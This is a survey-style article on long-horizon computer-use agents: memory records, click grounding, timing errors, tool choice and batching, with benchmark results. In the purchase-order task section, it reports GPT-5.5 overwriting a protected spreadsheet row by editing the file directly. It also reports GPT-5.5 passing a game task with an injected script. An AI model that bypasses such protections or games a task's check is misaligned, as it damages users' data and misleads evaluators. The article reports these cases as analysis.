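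Performance fell as tasks got longer, with both the full sequence and the summary. Shi and colleagues conclude that memory failures contribute more to the decline than misread screens or bad taps. The decline alone doesn't show that, because longer tasks also give more chances for a bad tap, and Shi and colleagues designed the tasks so that later steps depend on earlier results. The comparison between full sequences and summaries is better evidence, because the same models did better on the same tasks when only the form of their history changed. Memory must therefore account for at least some of the failures. Deng and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both propose keeping a written record of progress.

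### One expense claim, 492 turns

The conference expense claim from *OSWORLD 2.0* is a good case for following individual facts through a long task. These are some of the turns that XLANG Lab describes:

| Turn | What the agent has in front of it | What the claim needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The reimbursement guide | Account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare and 10148 for the subsistence allowance, and the rules on attachments |
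| 97 | An Airbnb receipt for three nights in San Diego | The total, $1,230.62 |
| 102 | An Airbnb receipt for four nights in Menlo Park | The total, $2,353.99 |
| 139 | The list of earlier claims | The employee number and the cost centre |
| 249 | The bank account, filtered to travel | Four charges to match against the receipts |
| 274 | A terminal window | Three Word documents of evidence, which a script has just put together |
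| 290 | The first page of the new claim | Name, cost centre, currency and type of claim |
| 492 | The submitted claim | |

The agent had to remember the account codes for at least 281 turns, from reading the guide to filling in the form. If the harness kept only the last three screenshots, the one showing the guide would have been gone for nearly all of that time. A screenshot of the form is little help, because a wrong code looks as plausible as the right one to an agent that has forgotten the guide.

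The agent did protect some of its facts. It checked the amounts against the bank about 40 turns before it began the form, and it used those amounts in the five expense lines it submitted. It also had the script save pictures of the evidence in the Word documents, where they would survive a loss of context.

On this task, Opus 4.7 entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left out some pictures. According to XLANG Lab, the agent carried much of the evidence through but lost track of these details before submitting the claim. The missing pictures fit that account well, since the agent had read the guide containing the rules on attachments on turn 9. The wrong location could just as easily be a misreading. The guide was open in another window when the task began, and checking it again would have taken a few turns. But a completed claim form looks the same whether or not it follows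 the guide, so a screenshot of the form would not have shown the agent that it needed to check.

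## Harnesses that keep a written record of progress

An agent with an up-to-date estimate of the task state can do without most of its old screenshots, so several research groups have built harnesses that keep this estimate as text. On each turn, the harness gives the model the current screenshot and the written record, carries out the action the model chooses, and has a model bring the record up to date. The text summary that Shi and colleagues compared with full histories is the simplest version. Four more elaborate designs work like this:

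| Record | What it stores | Who writes it, and when | What the harness discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary | A short account of what the agent has done | A separate language model, after every action | Earlier screenshots, actions and summaries |
| Anchors | Single facts and events, with links between them | The acting model, when something worth keeping happens | Earlier screenshots and actions |
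| Program | A plan with variables and loops, and a marker at the current step | The acting model: the plan at the start, the rest as it goes | Finished rounds of a loop |
| Checklist | A summary, finished and remaining subgoals, a verdict on the last action | A second call to the acting model, after every action | All but the last three screenshots |

### A running summary

Deng and colleagues split the agent into three models. A coordinator looks at the screenshot and the summary and writes one instruction, such as "Open the messaging section". An executor turns the instruction into a tap or some typing. A state tracker then writes the new summary m_t from the user's request q, the previous summary, and the executor's output u_t, which contains its reasoning and its action:

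m_t = π_s(q, m_{t−1}, u_t)

The tracker π_s receives no image. It works from what the executor meant to do and has to infer what happened.

In one task, the agent had to set up a Zoom meeting, send the invitation through the social app Tumblr and set an alarm. It copied the meeting link on step 9 and needed it on step 18, in a different app, where the screen didn't show the clipboard's contents. The summary still recorded that the agent had copied the meeting information to share it.

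Deng and colleagues trained the coordinator and then the tracker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a reward. The reward depended almost entirely on whether the executor's next action matched the correct one in the data. They did not grade the summaries, so the tracker learned to write whatever helped the other two models act correctly.

The researchers tested the design on recorded phone tasks and measured the share of steps on which the agent chose the right action with the right details. With GUI-R1-7B, a small screen-control model, as the executor, adding the coordinator and tracker raised that share from 38.8% to 53.7% on GUI-Odyssey, whose tasks average 15 steps, and from 43.7% to 48.5% on AMEX, whose tasks average 13. An agent that gets about half its steps right would still rarely finish a 15-step task. When the researchers replaced the tracker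 with a list of the last four actions, the scores fell to 42.5% and 42.1%. In their failure breakdown, lost state fell from 14% to 2%, while misread screens stayed about as common. The design needs three model calls per action instead of one, though the two added models are small.

### Anchors

Summaries tend to lose exact values, so Shi and colleagues' anchored memory stores each important fact as a separate entry, called an anchor. Each anchor has a type (such as a finished subgoal, an interruption or a constraint), its content, a pointer to the evidence on the screen, and links to other anchors. For the headphone task, the anchors hold the two prices and the conclusion that JD is cheaper, which links to both prices.

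On each turn, the agent retrieves the anchors relevant to the current screen and chooses an action. It then decides whether to add an anchor, change or cancel an old one, or add a link. Its instructions are to record only lasting events, so most taps aren't recorded. The model writes the action and any new anchor in the same reply, so the design doesn't need a separate model to keep the record.

All ten models that Shi and colleagues compared completed more tasks with anchors than with a summary. The completion rate rose from 56% to 65% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 41% to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 17% to 23% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Flash used about 2,500 tokens per step with anchors, 2,000 with a summary and 6,200 with the full sequence. It also took about three seconds longer per step with anchors than with a summary.

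The test probably favours the method somewhat. Shi and colleagues marked up the tasks with anchors and counted a task as complete when the agent reached the final anchor with its dependencies intact, so the scoring uses the same terms as the memory. The agents also worked through recorded screens, which stay the same when an agent taps the wrong thing.

### A program with variables and loops

Anchors record what has happened but don't lay out the rest of the task. *AgentProg* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the plan itself as the record. Before the first action, the model writes the task as a short program in ordinary language. For a to-do list, the program might open the note, store its items in a variable called task_list, and carry out each item in turn. The model can write this without knowing how many items there are.

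The harness keeps a marker, called the program counter, at the current step. On each turn, the model writes a few lines of code to carry out that step on the current screen. A second call then moves the marker to the next step, back to the start of a loop, or into a branch.

This structure determines what the agent forgets. When the agent moves from the third item to the fourth, the harness removes the screens and actions from the third but keeps the variables, so a phone number the agent read 50 steps ago is still available. When the agent returns to a step it has already done, the harness also supplies the previous result.

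The agent also keeps a "belief state", a set of assumptions that it compares with each new screenshot. For example, it might record that it is editing John Doe's contact and has filled in the name and email address. If the app then crashes and the home screen appears, the agent marks the entries as lost, reopens the app and fills them in again, instead of searching for a Save button that is no longer there.

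Tian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose actions and UI-TARS 1.5, a model trained for screen control, to locate the targets. They ran the agent on live simulated phones, using the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld and 19 longer ones that they built themselves and called AW-Extend. The longer tasks include entering 10 or 20 expense records and average more than 30 steps. The best competing agent scored 73.3% on AndroidWorld and 36.8% on AW-Extend, but most competitors ran on other models. The versions of AgentProg with one part removed give cleaner evidence, because the models stay the same:

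| Version | AndroidWorld | AW-Extend |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78.0% | 68.4% |
| Without variables in the plan | 64.2% | 50.0% |
| Without removing finished branches and loops | 61.6% | 39.5% |
| Without the belief state | 53.9% | 35.1% |

Without the belief state, the program did no better than the best competitor on the long tasks. This suggests that a plan and a tidy history help little unless the agent keeps checking its assumptions against the screen.

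The design is slow. On tasks that all three agents in the comparison of time and token use finished, AgentProg took an average of 44 minutes and wrote 180,000 tokens, compared with 5 minutes and 3,200 tokens for UI-TARS alone. Tian and colleagues argue that people will run long tasks in the background and care more about accuracy than speed.

### A checklist

A cheaper design can be added to an existing agent without retraining it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents*, call the same model a second time after every action:

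S_t = U(I, S_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_{t−1}, o_t)

Here, I is the user's instruction, S_{t−1} is the old record, r_{t−1} is the agent's last reasoning and action, and the two o's are the screenshots before and after that action. The updater U returns a new record containing a summary, a progress tracker and a verdict on whether the last action worked. The harness adds this record to the agent's next input, along with the last three screenshots and the text of all earlier turns.

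The progress tracker has four fields. In the headphone task, with invented wording, they would change like this:

| Moment | Task decomposition | Completed progress | Current subgoal | Remaining requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen, first time | Read JD price; read Taobao price; add cheaper pair to cart; share it | None | Read JD price | All four |
| JD product page | Same | JD price is 1,249 | Read Taobao price | Taobao price, cart, share |
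| Home screen, second time | Same | Same | Same, so open Taobao | Same |
| Taobao product page | Third item becomes "add JD pair to cart" | JD 1,249; Taobao 1,329 | Return to JD and add the pair | Cart, share |
| Home screen, third time | Same | Same | Same, so open JD | Same |
| JD page after tapping the cart button | Same | Both prices; JD pair in cart | Share the pair | Share |
| Confirmation that the message has gone | Same | All four items | None | None |

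On each visit to the home screen, the agent can read the current subgoal to see which app to open. If the screen hasn't changed after the agent taps to add a pair to the cart, the updater marks the result of that action as uncertain and suggests checking the cart, which may keep the agent from adding a second pair. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent without the record kept trying to remove a bookmark because the screen was slow to update. The agent with the record checked before retrying.

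They tested the checklist with two models on four sets of live phone tasks, one of which has a subset of memory tasks. Each cell gives the share of completed tasks without and with the record:

| Tasks | Qwen3.5-plus | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld | 43.0% → 55.0% | 49.0% → 58.0% |
| AndroidWorld | 61.2% → 57.8% | 51.7% → 55.2% |
| MemGUI-Bench | 26.6% → 28.9% | 42.2% → 43.0% |
| MemGUI-Bench, memory tasks only | 23.5% → 28.7% | 37.4% → 40.9% |
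| VenusBench-Mobile | 15.3% → 20.3% | 22.0% → 26.3% |

Most of the changes amount to only a few tasks, and the loss on AndroidWorld is four tasks out of 116, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single row. Zheng and colleagues attribute the large gain on MobileWorld to its long tasks that span several apps. Length can't be the whole explanation, because runs on MemGUI-Bench took about twice as many steps and the gain there was much smaller.

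Qwen3.5-plus scored 48% to 50% on MobileWorld when any one of the summary, the progress tracker or the verdict was removed. The three results are too close to show which part matters most. On AndroidWorld, where runs averaged only 13 steps, the version without the verdict scored 63.8%, higher than both the full record and the plain agent. The extra call adds as many as 1,024 output tokens per step and raises the number of screenshots sent from three to five.

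A written record may not be worth keeping for short tasks. In one failure, the updater split a task so finely that the agent ran out of steps inspecting items one by one, when it could have judged them all from one screen. In *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide when to keep a record. They ran the same tasks with and without the record and penalised record-keeping that added steps without improving the result. Their record also marks each item as remaining, finished or skipped, which suits repetitive work such as entering receipts. Their model has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and completed 76.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, about three percentage points more than a competitor with 230 billion.

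### Do newer models still benefit?

Written records probably still help stronger models, although none of the four papers tested a model as capable as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Anchors improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 22 points over the full sequence but improved the newer Gemini 3 Flash's by only 10, so the advantage may shrink as models improve. But *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of *OSWORLD 2.0*. The harness records work as complete only after a separate check.

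ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles with unstated rules. According to the Italian technology site Digitalic, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations. The difference suggests that even a very capable model depends on what the harness carries forward, though the second harness doesn't keep a structured record like the four above.

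Very small models may not be able to use a record that they have to write themselves. When Deng and colleagues prompted a single model to act as coordinator, tracker and executor without further training, a 32-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on GUI-Odyssey, while a 3-billion-parameter model lost 18. Having a stronger model write the record doesn't always help either. With GPT-5 as coordinator and tracker for the small executor, scores rose by 10 points on one benchmark and 4 on another but fell by 8 on the third. *MemU-Bench* (2026), which tests memory of a user's earlier sessions, found that plain summaries helped general models far more than models specialised for screens.

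### Notes in OpenAI's Codex

Coding agents also run out of context, and the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary written by the model. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the model two new abilities in Codex. Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, so details accumulate instead of being summarized repeatedly. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that it didn't write down. Both abilities were experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make them the default for Astra within weeks.

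The announcement doesn't measure how much the notes help. Astra is also much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding details in very long inputs. It scored 96.3%, against Sol's 73.8%, on OpenAI's test with eight similar passages hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens. A large window may therefore provide some of the same benefit as notes. The benefit is smaller with screenshots, which fill the window sooner. Text search wouldn't find a price in an old screenshot unless the harness had also stored the words on the screen.

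### When the record is wrong

A written record can make a misreading permanent. If the agent misreads JD's price as 1,349, the updater records that as completed progress, Taobao's 1,329 looks cheaper, and the agent puts the wrong pair in the cart. The screenshot of the JD page is no longer in the context window, and the agent has no reason to reopen the page. The updater's instructions also tell it to preserve verified progress from the previous record. An agent that kept all its screenshots would at least have the right price in its context window.

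Zheng and colleagues list this risk as a limitation. Their method compares screenshots, which catches actions that didn't work but not a misread price, because reading a price doesn't change the screen. They advise treating the record as guidance that shouldn't override what the current screen shows.

The running summary is the least protected against errors because the component that writes it has no screenshot to check. In the Zoom task, the agent should have typed "Business" as the meeting's topic but scrolled down instead. A few steps later, the summary described the meeting as scheduled "with all necessary details confirmed and saved". The coordinator can notice a problem on the current screen and change the plan, but it would first have to treat the summary as possibly wrong.

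Anchors offer more ways to correct an error. The agent can cancel a wrong anchor and use the links to find the conclusions that depended on it. The pointer to evidence should help too, but the reply format in Shi and colleagues' published instructions has no field for it. The agent also no longer has the earlier screenshot in its window.

AgentProg's belief state is the most active safeguard of the four, and the drop in scores without it suggests that false assumptions are common. But it can only catch an error that a later screen contradicts. If the agent wrongly believes a form is open, seeing the home screen exposes the mistake, but a wrong price stored in a variable can go unnoticed at least until the agent sees the product page again.

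Codex's search lets the agent check a note against the original text. A harness for screens could allow the same kind of check by saving every screenshot to disk and letting the agent reopen one by number. Checking JD's price before filling the cart would then take one extra call and the tokens for one more screenshot.

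## Why clicks and other tool calls go wrong

An agent with a perfect record of its progress can still click the wrong button. Tool calls go wrong in four ways. The agent may aim at the wrong target, pick the right target but act after it has moved, choose the wrong tool, or use the right tool with the wrong input or in the wrong mode. Fixing one of these mistakes can make another worse.

### The wrong target

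Researchers usually measure grounding, the matching of a description to a place on the screen, one click at a time. ScreenSpot-Pro, a common test of grounding in professional software, has 1,581 requests, each with a high-resolution screenshot and an instruction. A click counts only if it falls inside the target. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* covers programs such as Photoshop, Premiere, PyCharm and the chip-design program Quartus II, whose windows are full of small controls.

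Shrinking the screenshot makes small controls harder to hit. A toolbar icon 24 pixels wide on a 3,840-pixel-wide screen becomes 9 pixels wide if the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1,456 pixels across, as it must for some Claude models. The icon then fills about a tenth of the area that a single token covers.

Phoulady and Phoulady (2026), in *GroundCascade*, give these scores for ScreenSpot-Pro:

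| System | Correct clicks |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5, looking at closer and closer crops | 87.9% |
| GroundCascade, which combines two specialist models | 85.3% |
| Indeed-UI-32B, a specialist model, with one zoomed second look | 82.7% |
| Indeed-UI-32B, with one look at the full screen | 73.7% |

The last two rows use the same model, so the nine-point difference comes from the harness. After the model's first guess, the harness crops the screenshot to a region half as wide and half as high, centred on that guess, and has the model guess again. The second guess corrected 184 clicks and made 42 correct ones wrong. Cropping can cause errors by cutting off the toolbar or panel that identifies the target. For example, if two panels each have an "Add" button, the agent may need to see the panel titles to choose between them.

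Comparing the two looks also helps identify likely errors with little extra compute. When they landed within 1% of the screen's width and height of each other, the second was wrong 9.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% when they landed further apart. GroundCascade consults the other model only when the two looks land further apart, so it averages 2.56 model calls per click instead of the four needed to run both models twice every time.

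Icons are much harder for models to locate than text. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a general model trained further on simulated screen use hit 72.0% of the text targets in ScreenSpot-Pro but 32.9% of the icons. An icon is small and has no words to match against the instruction, so the model has to know what the symbol means in that program. Choosing which regions to inspect before answering also helps with icons, and in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) it raised one model's accuracy on icons in engineering-design software from 14.1% to 40.6%.

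Still, changing the model can matter more than changing the search method. *MHVF* (2026) collects published ScreenSpot-Pro results in which the older model OS-Atlas-7B scores between 31.0% and 49.7%, depending on the method used with it. KV-Ground-8B, a newer model of about the same size, scores 80.9% with its own method.

An agent that lands 92.7% of its clicks would land ten in a row 47% of the time. That is too pessimistic for ordinary work, because ScreenSpot-Pro collects difficult targets and an agent can often notice a miss and try again. But compounding misses would make a long job in Photoshop harder than a web form. Specialist systems also do worse on UI-Vision, another desktop test, where GroundCascade scored about 72%.

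### The right target, too late

An agent chooses each click from a screenshot, but the screen can change before the click arrives. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screenshot but is no longer valid on the screen when it arrives. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), a security paper about attackers who could change the screen during this delay, reports a mean of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks.

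In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent has to open the booking page for a Paris hotel on a travel site and select the Deluxe Suite. A promotional pop-up blocks the search results and keeps moving around the screen. In the run that XLANG Lab illustrates, the pop-up is in a different place in each of three screenshots. Each time, the agent correctly locates the Close button, but its click lands where the button used to be. The agent never closes the pop-up, yet concludes that it "keeps reappearing".

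XLANG Lab doesn't give the pop-up's speed. Suppose it moves in a straight line at 100 pixels per second, which would take it across a 1,920-pixel screen in about 19 seconds. With a delay of 6.51 seconds, the click misses by

100 × 6.51 = 651 pixels,

or about a third of the screen's width. If the Close button is 24 pixels wide and the agent aims at its centre, the click lands only if the button has moved less than 12 pixels. That would require a delay under 0.12 seconds, or a pop-up that moves slower than 2 pixels per second. If the pop-up changes direction, the miss may be smaller, but the agent can't tell from one screenshot.

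An agent could compare two screenshots, estimate the pop-up's speed and aim ahead of it. But it would also have to predict its own delay, and at this speed an error of one second moves the click by 100 pixels. XLANG Lab argues that extra reasoning cannot compensate for this delay when the target moves continuously. Extra reasoning may even make things worse, because the pop-up keeps moving while the model thinks. Taking a second look, which helps with small icons, may also make things worse here because each look adds a model call before the click.

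The delay doesn't always stop an agent. Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. Of the benchmark's six tasks with moving screens, it finished two, GPT-5.5 finished three and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished none. But GPT-5.5 passed one of its three, the dinosaur game built into Chrome, by putting a script into the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The script could react much faster than a loop of screenshots, so the result shows little about the model's own timing. Batching would reduce the number of turns, but the first click in each batch would be just as late.

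If the harness takes a screenshot before a page has reacted, the agent sees the old page and may click "Add to cart" again. XLANG Lab's harness waits three seconds after every action, which gives most software time to respond. For an agent that makes 318 calls one at a time, those waits add up to about 16 minutes per task. The waits don't help with the moving pop-up, because the model's delay comes after the screenshot.

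*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes a way to separate timing errors from aiming errors. An agent has to click a moving balloon, once with the screen paused while the model thinks and once with the balloon still moving. If the agent succeeds only when the screen is paused, its aim is good enough and the delay causes the misses. The same delay can make an agent miss an event, such as a notification that appears and disappears between two screenshots. Clicking faster would not help, because the harness has to keep monitoring the screen while the model thinks.

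### The wrong tool for the job

Notifications matter in OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task. The agent works for an accountant, whose manager has posted budget limits, permitted vendors and some exceptions in a chat channel. While the agent is reading the purchase requests, a notification shows that the manager is reversing an earlier decision about a Canon camera for the marketing team. A later message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor, so entries the agent has already made may now be wrong. In this task, GPT-5.5 overwrote a row of the workbook and Opus 4.7 missed an approval.

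GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row by editing the workbook's underlying file, when it should have added new rows below it. A modern Excel workbook is a compressed bundle of text files, and a script can change any cell in it, including cells that a spreadsheet program would refuse to edit. The script must also identify which rows are free. Opus 4.7 avoided overwriting the row by using the spreadsheet program, but it missed the approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 made both mistakes and also recorded rejected purchases.

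Opus 4.7's failure suggests that choosing the right tool for the edit was not enough. The approval was in the chat window, and Opus 4.7 would have seen it if it had reopened the channel before finishing. An agent could reasonably edit the rows with a script, check the result in the spreadsheet program, and look for changes in the chat window.

By XLANG Lab's estimate, GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and direct calls to programs, while Opus 4.7 put about 37% into those and as much into the interface. The benchmark's appendix instead sorts whole runs by their main approach:

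| Model | Mainly code or files | Mainly the interface | Mixed | Mostly searching, retrying or switching | Runs that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 5% | 20% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 27% | 47% | 12% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 14% | 62% | 7% | 22% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13% | 11% | 33% | 43% | 45% |

XLANG Lab suggests that wavering between styles can itself make an agent fail, since the model that switched most, MiniMax M3, also scored zero most often. But the lab calls this pattern descriptive, and each model ran only once. In the benchmark's table of outcomes, the link disappears without MiniMax M3. Opus 4.7 spent more runs searching and switching than GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6 did, yet it had the fewest zeros. (The main text gives Opus 4.7 a zero rate of 31%, but the table implies 17%.) Failure could also cause the switching, because an agent that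 is already failing has more reason to try something else.

Extra tools don't always help either. For *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people, most of them paid crowd workers, supplied their own computer tasks. Two unnamed agents attempted each task on identical cloud computers, and the person who supplied it judged whether each had succeeded. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call programs directly, had completed 60.1% of the tasks on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, but people judged it correct on only 41.8% of the tasks it attempted for them. Claude Sonnet 4, which worked through the screen, was judged correct on 52.0%.

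The researchers attribute CoAct-1's weakness to two problems. It used code for jobs that a few clicks would have done better, and when a tool call failed, the error often didn't appear on the screen, so a person watching the replay couldn't tell what had happened. CoAct-1 was competitive on technical work such as debugging, and its successful runs took only about three steps.

The comparison is weaker evidence against tools than it looks. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its score has a margin of error of about nine points either way. It also ran on a different model from Claude Sonnet 4, and it still beat two agents that worked through the screen, OpenAI's Operator (37.4%) and one built on GPT-5 (34.3%). All of these agents date from 2025, and newer models may choose tools better. The narrower finding that an agent with more tools has more ways to pick the wrong one will probably still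 hold.

### The right tool with the wrong input or in the wrong mode

An agent that correctly chooses the mouse can still click once where it should click twice. *CUADebug* gives an example from LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, in which an agent had to turn barely visible slide numbers red. On its second step, the agent clicked once on the number to select the text, but this selected the frame around the text instead. The agent then applied the formatting and reported success many steps later, but the number was still a faint grey.

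The final screenshot shows that something went wrong, but not that the second step caused it. The harness had carried out the click exactly as requested, so it had no error to return.

In another *CUADebug* case, the agent had to draw a line chart in a spreadsheet. At step 21 it proceeded as if it had already selected "Points and Lines", although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. It continued through the remaining dialogs and produced a chart with no lines. Misreading the screen had the same effect as choosing the wrong option.

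Text entry causes similar errors. Users of Computer Agent Arena saw agents add new text after the old text in a field instead of replacing it. For example, an agent changing "Anna" to "Maria" in a form would produce "AnnaMaria". Typed text goes to the active part of the screen and is added to what is already there, unless the agent first selects the old text.

Such mistakes are hard to trace afterwards. *CUADebug* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for inspecting the screenshots before and after any step and asked it to find where failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet first went wrong. It named the same step as the human reviewers in 29.4% of cases, and both the same step and the same type of error in 19.6%. A newer model would probably do better. People don't always agree on the type either, because a mistake can fit more than one category. The reviewers classed the slide-number mistake as a wrong target,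 although their scheme also has a category for the wrong kind of click.

### Where failures begin

Reviewers for *CUADebug* worked backwards through 184 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 on the original OSWorld to find the earliest mistake that caused each failure. In 110 runs, that mistake was in reasoning or control, such as ignoring a constraint or stopping too soon. In 36 it was a misread screen, in 25 it was the wrong target or the wrong kind of click, and in 13 it was something outside the agent, such as software that responded too slowly.

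The figure of 25 understates tool misuse, because the reviewers counted wrong inputs as reasoning errors and timing problems as outside causes. Even so, relatively few failures began with bad aim. This fits the comparison of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0. XLANG Lab's counts of screen trouble there are higher because they include any run with noticeable trouble, whether or not it caused the failure.

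For current models, the best evidence comes from Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, who tested nine models on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The agents saw only screenshots and had to work through the visible interface, without shell commands. Their list of typical failures gives no frequencies, but it covers most of the ways in which such agents fail:

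| Failure | What the agent does | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Selects a neighbouring button, the wrong cell or an outdated menu item | Wrong target |
| Semantic interpretation | Misreads text, labels or the contents of a document | Misread screen |
| State tracking | Forgets copied values or repeats a finished part of the task | Lost track |
| Persistence | Makes the edit but doesn't save, export or send it | Lost track |
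| Timing and dialogs | Acts before a program has loaded, or types into a dialog | Bad timing |
| Input or tool syntax | Types in the wrong field, or uses a shortcut from another system | Wrong input or mode |
| Transfer | Moves an incomplete file, or the wrong one, between devices | Lost track |

The list doesn't include choosing the wrong tool, probably because these agents had so few tools to choose from. Some failures also fit more than one category. In one banking task, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. Both calls were correctly formed, and the second was a mistake only because the first had already gone through.

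Results varied far more between platforms for models than for people:

| | Linux | Android | Windows | macOS | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 72.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 81.3% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 18.8% |

Using only a mouse and keyboard, both models beat people on Linux, so models can click well enough for long tasks on at least one system. Each platform had only 48 tasks, but Opus 5.5's 44-point gap between Linux and iOS is too large to be chance. People's scores suggest that the iOS tasks weren't harder in general.

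Shen and colleagues point to the conventions of each system, such as the spinning wheels phones use for choosing dates. Models have probably also had more practice on Linux, since OSWorld and many similar training environments run on it. Part of the gap may come from the harness. The desktop harness takes positions in pixels, while the iOS harness asks for fractions of the screen's width and height, such as 0.42 and 0.77, though its instructions also allow pixels. Running the same model on the same iOS tasks with a different action format would show how much the format matters.

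## Giving screen agents other tools: batching, code, accessibility trees and skills

An agent that can only click and type needs a long series of small actions for every job, and each action adds delay and may miss its target. Harness builders have tried to shorten the series by letting the agent send several actions before it looks at the screen again, use code or call an application directly, read a text list of the on-screen controls, or follow stored instructions for a known task.

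### Batching

XLANG Lab ran two Claude models on the *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks both with a single tool call per turn and with batching. Turns, calls and cost are averages per task:

| Model | Calls per turn | Binary score | Partial score | Turns | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 | $72 |
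| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 | $34 |

Batching cut the number of turns roughly in half, but the agents did more in each turn. Opus 4.8 sent about 4.7 calls per turn and made two and a half times as many calls overall. The extra calls probably offset most of the saving, since the cost per task fell by only about 5%.

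With batching, the binary scores rose by about two finished tasks out of 108 for Opus 4.8 and five for Opus 4.7. A gain of two could easily be chance. A gain of five is less likely to be, but Opus 4.7's partial score didn't rise at all, so batching did not help it get further on the average task. The turn limit doesn't explain much of the gain, because raising it from 300 to 500 without batching had added less than a point to Opus 4.7's binary score. The reduction in turns is a more certain benefit, and it matters because, as XLANG Lab points out, each turn adds delay and another point at which the screen can change.

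The drawback of batching is that the agent doesn't see the screen between actions. Suppose it has to delete rows 4, 5 and 6 from an online list by clicking the bin icon beside each, and it sends all three clicks together. After the first click, every row below moves up by one. The click aimed at row 5 then deletes what used to be row 6, and the click aimed at row 6 deletes what used to be row 8. The harness still returns "OK" for each click. Deleting from the bottom up would avoid the problem, but the agent has to think of that in advance.

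A harness can make batches safer by checking between actions. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that lets the model include waiting steps in a batch. For example, the model can tick a box, wait until it shows as ticked, and then press a button. If the wait times out or an action fails, the harness stops the batch and reports where it stopped. It also blocks a click at a screen position if the arrangement of windows has changed since the last screenshot. This catches a new dialog box, but it would probably miss the deleted rows and the moving pop-up on the travel site, because those change only what is inside a window.

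### Code and application tools

One call to a program can replace several clicks. Installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four actions with the mouse and one with a suitable tool. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that adds 158 such tools, for seven applications, to the tasks of the original OSWorld. Agents call the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to outside software. On every turn they can choose between a tool and the mouse or keyboard. By the researchers' count, tools could save effort in 250 of the 361 tasks.

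Two later studies used the same benchmark. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, tested several existing models and trained a small one to choose between the screen and the tools. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, compared two versions of another small model, one that writes out its reasoning before acting and one that doesn't. These are the shares of tasks completed within 50 turns:

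| Study | Model | Screen only | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.7% | 43.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 48.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | ToolCUA-8B, trained to choose | 42.9% | 46.8% |
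| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, without reasoning | 25.4% | 19.5% |

The studies used different subsets of tasks and different harnesses, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. In the 2025 tests, the models that were worst with the mouse gained the most. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the model that was best with the mouse lost the most. Claude 4 Sonnet gained in one study and lost in the other, which suggests that how a harness presents its tools matters as much as the tools themselves.

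A long list of tools can lower a model's performance. Jia and colleagues normally showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When they listed all 158, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score within 15 turns fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. But with a short list, the model has to do more with the mouse. *HybridCUA* (2026) argues for shell commands because, unlike ready-made tools, they aren't tied to particular applications.

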